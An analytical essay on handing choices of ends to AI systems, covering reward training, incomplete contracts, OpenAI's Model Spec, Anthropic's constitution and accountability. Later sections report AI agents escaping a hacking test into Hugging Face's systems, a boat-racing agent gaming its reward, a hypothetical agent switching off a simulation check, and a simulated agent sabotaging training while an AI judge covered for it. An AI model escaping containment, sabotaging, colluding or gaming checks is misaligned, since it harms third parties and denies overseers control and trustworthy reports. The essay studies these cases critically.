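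Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare a model's answers, and a second program learns from those comparisons to give each answer a single score. Developers then train the model to produce higher-scoring answers. Sarma argues that a system built this way has no real prohibitions. If accuracy adds 100 points to the score, the system will give it up for anything that adds 101.

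Sarma extends the argument to systems without a single stated score. A system with several objectives must still balance them, which implies a rate of exchange. A system that ranks its objectives must eventually stop pursuing the first and start on the second, and Sarma thinks this reveals what the first is worth. A filter that blocks forbidden answers is only external control, because it works from a finite list.

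The reply about several objectives is convincing, but the other two less so. A program can delete every option that breaks a rule before it ranks the rest, so it can't choose a forbidden option, however high that option would have scored. Sarma is right that a list will miss some cases. But a hospital that wants its program never to use a patient's race needs the restriction to work, whether or not the program follows it as a norm.

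The bigger difficulty is that the argument infers how a system operates from how it was trained. Sarma accepts that evolution selected human beings for reproductive success without making them calculate it in every decision. Training may likewise have given a language model stable dispositions to refuse certain requests, and the scoring program need not be running when the model answers a user. Whether those dispositions hold under pressure needs testing. Users can sometimes talk models out of them, but that does not settle the matter, since people's principles also give way. Sarma also concedes that no outside observation can prove that even a human being has the required ability to stop, and leaves open whether a system with parts other than an optimiser could have it. The argument therefore applies at most to systems that do nothing but maximise, and Sarma does not show that every trained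 language model is one.

Sarma also calls the responsibility gap a "mirage", arguing that a machine that cannot follow norms cannot be responsible, so all the responsibility stays with people. But Matthias had already accepted that the machine was not responsible. To close the gap, Sarma would have to show that in each case some person had enough control over the harm and could have known about it.

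### Judgement as something owed

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), objects to delegation even when the machine is right. She thinks people who are sentenced to life in prison, or denied a treatment that could save them, are entitled to a decision by somebody who understands what it means for them. She calls this *bearing the moral weight*. It is a form of respect that people owe each other as moral equals, and that judges and doctors owe in particular because of their roles. A machine cannot give it. She also argues that people who hand over such decisions lose some of their own dignity, because they stop exercising the abilities they need to govern themselves.

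This argument doesn't depend on how the machine works, so it applies to a single score, a set of rules or a language model. It also opposes Danaher's, because Susienka thinks the distress he wants to spare the doctor is part of what the patient is owed. She doesn't think having a human approve the output would be enough, because officials under pressure may seldom overrule the machine and may simply take the blame when it fails.

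Susienka overstates one of her points when she writes that we learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A doctor who knows that an operation kills one patient in three has good reason to warn the patient in front of her. Susienka's main claim is more plausible, but it describes a judge who pays attention. A defendant whose judge hears forty cases in a day may get a human decision without much recognition. People may also care less about recognition in some settings. A man claiming a small benefit might prefer a correct payment on Monday to waiting six weeks while an official reflects on his circumstances.

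### Whether anyone could check the machine's choice

Danaher says people should delegate a tragic choice only to a system they know to be reliable. For a choice of means, reliability is fairly clear. If a program predicts that a drug will prevent strokes, doctors can check the prediction by counting strokes. But if it ranks preventing strokes above relieving chronic pain, counting outcomes won't show whether the ranking is right.

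Some philosophers think there are moral facts that are true whatever anyone believes. If so, a machine might know them better than people do, but its principals would have trouble finding out whether it did. They could compare its conclusions with their own, but agreement would give them little reason to delegate, and disagreement could mean either that the machine was wrong or that they were. A record of good factual predictions would not help much, since an excellent forecaster can have terrible aims.

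Human moral judgement may not be a trustworthy standard either. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* hold that natural selection shaped people's values because those values helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, which casts doubt on whether they track moral facts. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments imply for giving AI systems good values. If the arguments are right, a machine that learned its values from people may have learned their mistakes too, and people would have no reliable values to check it against.

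People can partly check the machine's decision by finding out whether it relied on something false, contradicted itself, or changed its answer when only a patient's name changed. They can also read its reasons. But if those reasons persuade them, they have accepted the end and can defend it as their own, so they no longer need to rely on the machine's judgment.

If there are no moral facts of this kind, the machine cannot be better at discovering them, so its principals need another reason to delegate. They might want to end a quarrel, save time, avoid favouritism or spare a doctor's feelings. These are reasonable aims, and people can check whether delegation achieves them, though a lottery or a committee would sometimes do as well. They might also want the machine to work out what they would value after careful thought. The mother could check the machine's answer by asking whether she recognises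 it as her own. A hospital's patients would first have to agree on whose considered values to use and how to combine them.

### The case for delegation

People may still choose ends badly. A hospital's budget may follow last year's, with a little more for the consultant who complained most. Central bankers have never had to state how much lost output they would accept for lower inflation, and the liver score stopped at five years because its developers lacked data beyond that. A defender of machines can fairly ask why people should insist on an arbitrary human choice that hardly anyone will question.

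Bias is a further reason. Danaher reports an argument by Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues that human decision-makers often make discriminatory trade-offs in their heads, where nobody can examine them, while an algorithm forces people to spell them out. The debate began in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Researchers then showed that several reasonable standards of fairness usually cannot all be met at once. Invented figures show why:

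| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk and will reoffend | 40 (80% of those rated high-risk) | 16 (80% of those rated high-risk) |
| Rated high-risk but will not reoffend | 10 (20% of those who will not) | 4 (5% of those who will not) |

A high-risk rating is equally accurate in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to receive one. The court could remove this difference by rating 16 harmless people in group B as high-risk instead of 4. But a high-risk rating in group B would then be correct at most 56% of the time, since only 20 people in that group will reoffend. A judge who decides by instinct makes a similar trade-off, perhaps without ever knowing it.

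This is a good argument for stating the trade-off, but it doesn't show that a machine should make it. Once the court can see the table, somebody still has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, and a legislature could do that in public. The argument also conflicts with Danaher's, because the same system cannot both expose its trade-offs to protect defendants and hide them to spare officials. Danaher accepts that algorithms can make tragic choices more obvious, but answers that designers could sometimes make a system opaque on purpose, so that nobody has to face exactly what was sacrificed.

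The comparison with careless human choices is harder to answer. If nobody is going to examine a hospital's priorities anyway, a machine might choose no worse than a person, and it could at least treat similar patients alike. It could also repeat the same arbitrary choice everywhere. When one consultant turns a patient away, she may find another who weighs her case differently, but if every hospital uses the same program, they may all refuse her.

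## AI assistants and agents: written rules on which goals a system may pursue

Most people who use AI never decide to hand over a choice of ends, but the system has to work out what their instructions leave unsaid. A program that divides a hospital's budget does one job, so people can at least argue beforehand about what it should count. A general-purpose *AI assistant*, which answers requests in ordinary language, may get a different job every few minutes. An *AI agent* also acts on its own, for example by running programs, sending messages or spending money. The companies that make these systems now publish documents about whose goals a system should pursue and how far it should pursue them.

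### Instructions as incomplete contracts

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all his files. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this kind of failure to a gap in a contract. A *complete contract* would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance, and hardly anyone can write one. An offer of $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't say that the farmer is excused if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas, though both sides assume so. Contracts have such gaps because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and some conditions are too hard to describe or to prove in court. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

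The same difficulties affect a *reward function*, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for the points it earned. It learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such gaps between the reward and the designer's goal are routine and mostly unavoidable, even when the designer is careful.

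Human contracts are incomplete, but they work because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a firm pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and one day somebody leaves a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed if she broke it. Lawyers call unwritten obligations like this one *implied terms*. A robot whose reward depends only on boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI systems will need some way to consult the same outside norms. They do not want engineers to program in a fixed list of norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, the vase would not matter if the boxes held equipment for badly injured patients.

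Large language models have made the vase problem easier since 2018, because they can usually work out from human writing that people don't want their belongings smashed. Implied terms help less when people disagree about them or when no custom covers the situation.

### "Cut our support costs"

Suppose a manager at a software company tells an AI agent to cut the cost of customer support, which takes 10,000 calls a month. The agent finds two plans. Employing fewer people to answer the phones would save £20,000 a month but make each caller wait 15 minutes longer. Rewriting a confusing invoice that prompts many of the calls would save £12,000 a month without making anyone wait longer.

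The first plan saves £8,000 more but takes up 2,500 more hours of callers' time. It is better only if an hour of a caller's time is worth less than £3.20 (£8,000/2,500). The manager never mentioned callers' time, so an AI agent that compares only the savings treats that time as worthless.

Her instruction leaves other value-laden choices open:

- whether to give priority to the customers who pay most or to those who find the software hardest to use
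- whether to dismiss staff or wait for them to leave
- how many wrong answers to accept from a cheap chatbot, and whether a mistake about tax is worse than one about a password
- whether to make refunds harder to find
- whether to look for savings this quarter or over three years

Economists sometimes recommend selling the business to the agent, who then keeps the savings but also loses money when customers are annoyed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the equivalent for an AI system would be a reward that reflects everything the company cares about. Such a reward would make the system less likely to neglect some tasks, as English hospitals did under their targets. But somebody would still have to decide what the company cares about and how much.

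The AI agent could ask the manager about every item on the list, though she delegated the job partly to avoid such questions. An example in OpenAI's latest Model Spec offers a compromise. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may rely on a preference he mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets him correct it. Similarly, the AI agent could recommend rewriting the invoice and add that it had valued callers' time at more than £3.20 an hour. A manager who reads this and approves the plan has decided for herself how much weight to give callers' time, but she may approve it without noticing the note if it is on page nine of a report.

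### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. According to Infobae, OpenAI sets the limits, developers who build products on its models direct those products within them, and users direct the work within OpenAI's limits and the developers' directions. OpenAI calls its system for deciding which instructions prevail the *chain of command*.

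OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), published before the revision, explains the difference between hard rules and defaults. No user or developer can override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. A default applies until someone asks for something else. For instance, the model avoids abusing people by default, but it will generally make fun of a user who asks it to.

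The company's mission is to benefit humanity, but it writes that this is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should follow the chain of command even when some people would dislike the result. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first asks the user to justify such a company ethically.

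OpenAI also promises to train its models to benefit users rather than to increase revenue or keep people on the product for no good reason. This addresses a problem that *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) illustrates with a social network. A woman joins because all her friends have, but the designers built the network for a different end, which is to maximise the time she spends looking at the screen.

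For most everyday requests, the Model Spec comes close to the separation view, and OpenAI defends it much as Stephen Pepper defended lawyers who serve lawful aims they dislike. If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions that it thought good for society, it "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument is stronger for OpenAI than for a lawyer, because a client whom one lawyer refuses can usually find another with different opinions, while one company's policy applies to everybody who uses its models. But OpenAI's willingness to help has an equally wide effect, since a model that writes a good plan for every would-be tobacco company may do more for the industry than any single consultant could.

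OpenAI sets some of the ends itself. It accepts that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgements, and its staff make them. Anyone at the company may propose a change to the document, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI therefore has to answer for the limits and defaults, while users and developers have to answer for what they ask within them. Outsiders can read the document and complain about it, and OpenAI says many changes came from public feedback. But outsiders cannot overrule the company, and their main sanction is to use a different product.

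The model still has some discretion. According to a release note reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revision clarifies how GPT should "exercise judgment in unfamiliar situations while remaining faithful to human direction and oversight". This judgement includes specifying ends, because the model must decide what the manager probably meant by "costs" to be faithful to her intention.

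The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that limiting side effects used to be a root-level principle, which users and developers cannot override, and is now a user-level one, which a user can override explicitly. He regrets the change, but it helps accountability in one way. A manager who wants the AI agent to ignore side effects now has to say so, whereas the dial in the die-roll experiments let people avoid being so explicit.

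### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic gives its model, Claude, more responsibility for ends than OpenAI gives its models. Thezvi describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to the emphasis on "character and virtue" in Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

In the version Anthropic published in January 2026, businesses and users still set Claude's tasks within Anthropic's limits. A few prohibitions are absolute, including one on helping to make weapons that could kill many people. Otherwise, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgement instead of writing a rule for each case. It wants Claude to have good values of its own, such as honesty and concern for the people its work affects. Claude may refuse a task it considers seriously wrong, even one from Anthropic. But it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape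 in order to stop people from correcting it or shutting it down.

Claude has more freedom to refuse than Max Weber's official. It is like a soldier who may decline to fight but may not mutiny. Businesses that use Claude agree to Anthropic's usage policies and take responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms, while Anthropic remains answerable for the values it tries to give the model.

A company is harder to hold to a description of good character than to a rule. If an OpenAI model lectures the tobacco entrepreneur, he can point to the example that forbids it. If Claude refuses a request that seems harmless, a critic has to argue that Claude weighed the considerations badly, and Anthropic can reply that reasonable judgements differ. But neither company could write a rule for every choice like the one about the £3.20, and a system with good judgement might at least notice that callers'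 time matters.

Suppose the manager tells her AI agent to make refunds as hard to find as the law allows. The tobacco example suggests that an OpenAI model should help without comment, while the constitution gives Claude clearer grounds to object on the customers' behalf. But neither model's response can be predicted with confidence. OpenAI's document also includes honesty and minimising harm as values, and CNA reports that the company admitted its current models do not fully reflect the new version.

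CNA thinks OpenAI's October revision echoes Anthropic's approach, while thezvi, who compared the old and new texts, thinks the two approaches may now differ more. Both may be right, because OpenAI now groups its guidance under values but has also removed sections that asked the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described the removal as retiring guidance on style, but thezvi objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

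### Norms that suit a role

Both companies start from what people want and then add limits. Much research on *AI alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, also starts there. It assumes that a system should satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of everyone it affects. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

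One objection to designing AI systems to satisfy people's preferences is that a person's preferences change and may conflict from one situation to another. Suppose a man asks his assistant on Monday to help him stop ordering takeaways, and on Friday night tells it to order a curry. Both preferences are sincere, so a system that aims to satisfy his preferences needs some further reason to follow one of them. Preferences also leave out why people want things. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes cannot put those values on a single scale, as Ruth Chang's work on hard choices suggests. When a system combines many people's preferences, people can gain by misreporting what they want, and the most popular result may still be unacceptable.

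Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role. A program with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job, and a general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards. On Friday night, a good assistant might remind the man once of what he said on Monday and then order the curry. In the support example, the company, its staff and its customers might agree that an AI agent may shorten calls but must never hide a refund the company owes.

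This would help most with familiar jobs, such as pharmacist or translator, because people already have fairly detailed expectations of them, and those expectations supply many of the implied terms an instruction leaves out. The same expectations would also give customers some protection, even though customers are not the AI agent's principals.

The ideal of a good assistant is much vaguer than that of a good lawyer, and someone has to specify it. American lawyers have had a written code for generations, yet the Supreme Court still had to decide whether Robert McCoy or his lawyer could choose to admit the killings. An AI assistant may also have several roles at once, such as saving money for a manager while solving a customer's problem over the phone. The norms of each role may be clear without settling which role takes priority.

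Negotiation may not be fair either. The company can send a lawyer to the meeting, while customers who are bad with computers may never hear of it. Even a standard that all the negotiators accept can be unjust to people who took no part. David Luban's criticism of lawyers also applies here, since following a role's norms excuses someone only to the extent that having a role with those norms is justified.

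### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. Nobody directed each step. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

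DeBardeleben objects to the claim that the model "went rogue", because on the available evidence it kept pursuing the goal it had been given. It was looking for solutions to the test's problems when it broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had authorised the test but not the break-in. He thinks it is more useful to ask how a system trying to do well on a test gained the power to act on computers outside the test.

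If the separation view applied, OpenAI would answer for testing hacking skills, which is reasonable for a developer to do, and the AI agents would answer for breaking into another company. But the AI agents could not compensate Hugging Face or lose their jobs, so OpenAI had to answer for the means as well.

This was fair even though the escape route was a security flaw nobody had known about, because OpenAI's staff could still foresee the kind of harm. They had built a system to break into computers and made it less likely to refuse, so they had good reason to ask what would happen if it got out. Like the drunk driver, they had enough control and knowledge earlier.

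They had less control once the attack began. The AI agents worked at machine speed, as DeBardeleben notes, and a person could hardly have checked thousands of actions a day as they happened. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the ability to decide in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this distinction matters for AI. OpenAI had the right to stop its own test, but that right is of little use unless someone is watching closely enough to know when to stop it. A company that gives software this much freedom should therefore also answer for how well it monitors the software.

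DeBardeleben writes that the AI agents exploited ordinary weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. The company also owed its customers an explanation of those weaknesses, as a bank would after a robbery, but this does not make it responsible for the break-in.

### Whether a sanction can reach an AI system

An AI system can clearly cause harm, and its developer can change it afterwards, but it is less clear whether anyone can hold the system itself to account. Loi and Spielkamp divide accountability into responsibility, answerability and sanctionability. An answerable party can and will reveal its reasons to someone entitled to ask for them. Loi and Spielkamp count blame and loss of business as sanctions, as well as legal punishment.

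DeBardeleben thinks sanctions don't work on AI systems. He imagines an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could loosen the limits on numerical error, or turn off the check that shows something is wrong. Either change would let the simulation finish but give the scientists a worthless result. A human scientist might be tempted to do the same, but she knows beforehand that she could lose her position. If the AI agent does it, engineers may retrain it or shut it down, but the serious consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

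An AI agent might predict that switching off the check will mislead the scientists and even lead engineers to retrain the agent. DeBardeleben answers that predicting a consequence is different from having something to lose by it. The woman who carries boxes has both kinds of reason to avoid the vase, since she knows from custom what the firm expects and will suffer if she ignores it. A language model can learn what people expect without having a job or a reputation to protect.

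He argues that good behaviour and accountability differ, so a company cannot show that it has accountability by measuring good behaviour. He does not claim that people behave better than machines. A well-trained AI agent may cheat less often than a frightened scientist, and many organisations punish the wrong person or nobody.

In 2004, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argued that an artificial agent can be a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its internal state without an immediate outside cause, and can learn to change the rules by which it operates (reported in Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*). They thought such an agent could be made accountable for what it does.

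These properties explain why correcting an AI system can work, but they seem too weak for accountability. A dog has all three, since it responds to its surroundings, acts without being prompted and learns from experience. If it bites the postman, its owner may train it or have it put down, but the owner owes the postman the explanation. Unlike a dog, a language model can at least produce an explanation.

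In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons serve as an account, without claiming that it is a moral agent. They trained versions of three small models on examples that either followed or broke ordinary norms of fairness. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether an assistant that discovers a user's secret debts should tell his partner. The versions trained on norm-breaking examples tended to cite self-interest as the reason for their choices. Instructions in the system prompt could suppress this pattern or bring it out.

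A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. Nguyen and colleagues reply that people who judge a human being also have to rely on his explanation, because they cannot observe his thoughts. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a manager who lies to an inquiry risks further punishment, while a model risks nothing by giving a false account. The researchers also found that their models' stated reasons systematically diverged from the models' actions. Such explanations are more useful as evidence about the people who trained and instructed the model, which is mainly how the researchers want to use them.

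Those people can be hard to identify. Loi and Spielkamp describe a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with a program because her managers expect it and leave her no time to do anything else. Nobody has told her that the program is unsuitable for some of the jobs. If a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, she can truthfully say that the program seemed the fairest method available, but this doesn't help him. The managers who chose the program and gave her too little training may not have to answer to him.

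Society holds companies liable for autopilots and medical devices rather than punishing the machines, and it could do the same with AI agents. DeBardeleben accepts most of this objection, but he points out that a lawsuit comes after the harm. Fear of a lawsuit therefore has to lead the company to set up controls that operate before the AI agent acts. The system that proposes a risky action should not be the only one to approve it. The software company could let its AI agent draft a plan, have a reviewer check the plan against customers' complaints, and require the manager's approval before anyone loses a job.

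A second AI system is not always an independent reviewer. DeBardeleben cites a simulation by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it opposed the run too. Human colleagues also cover for each other, but a company can at least choose a reviewer with different information and a different task.

Developers might one day build AI systems that want to keep operating or maintain a good reputation, and such systems might respond to threats. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would make them safer. OpenAI, in its revised Model Spec, asks models to support human oversight and correction, and Anthropic asks much the same of Claude. An AI agent that feared being shut down would have a reason to resist oversight and correction, and to hide from the scientists that the check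 had been switched off.
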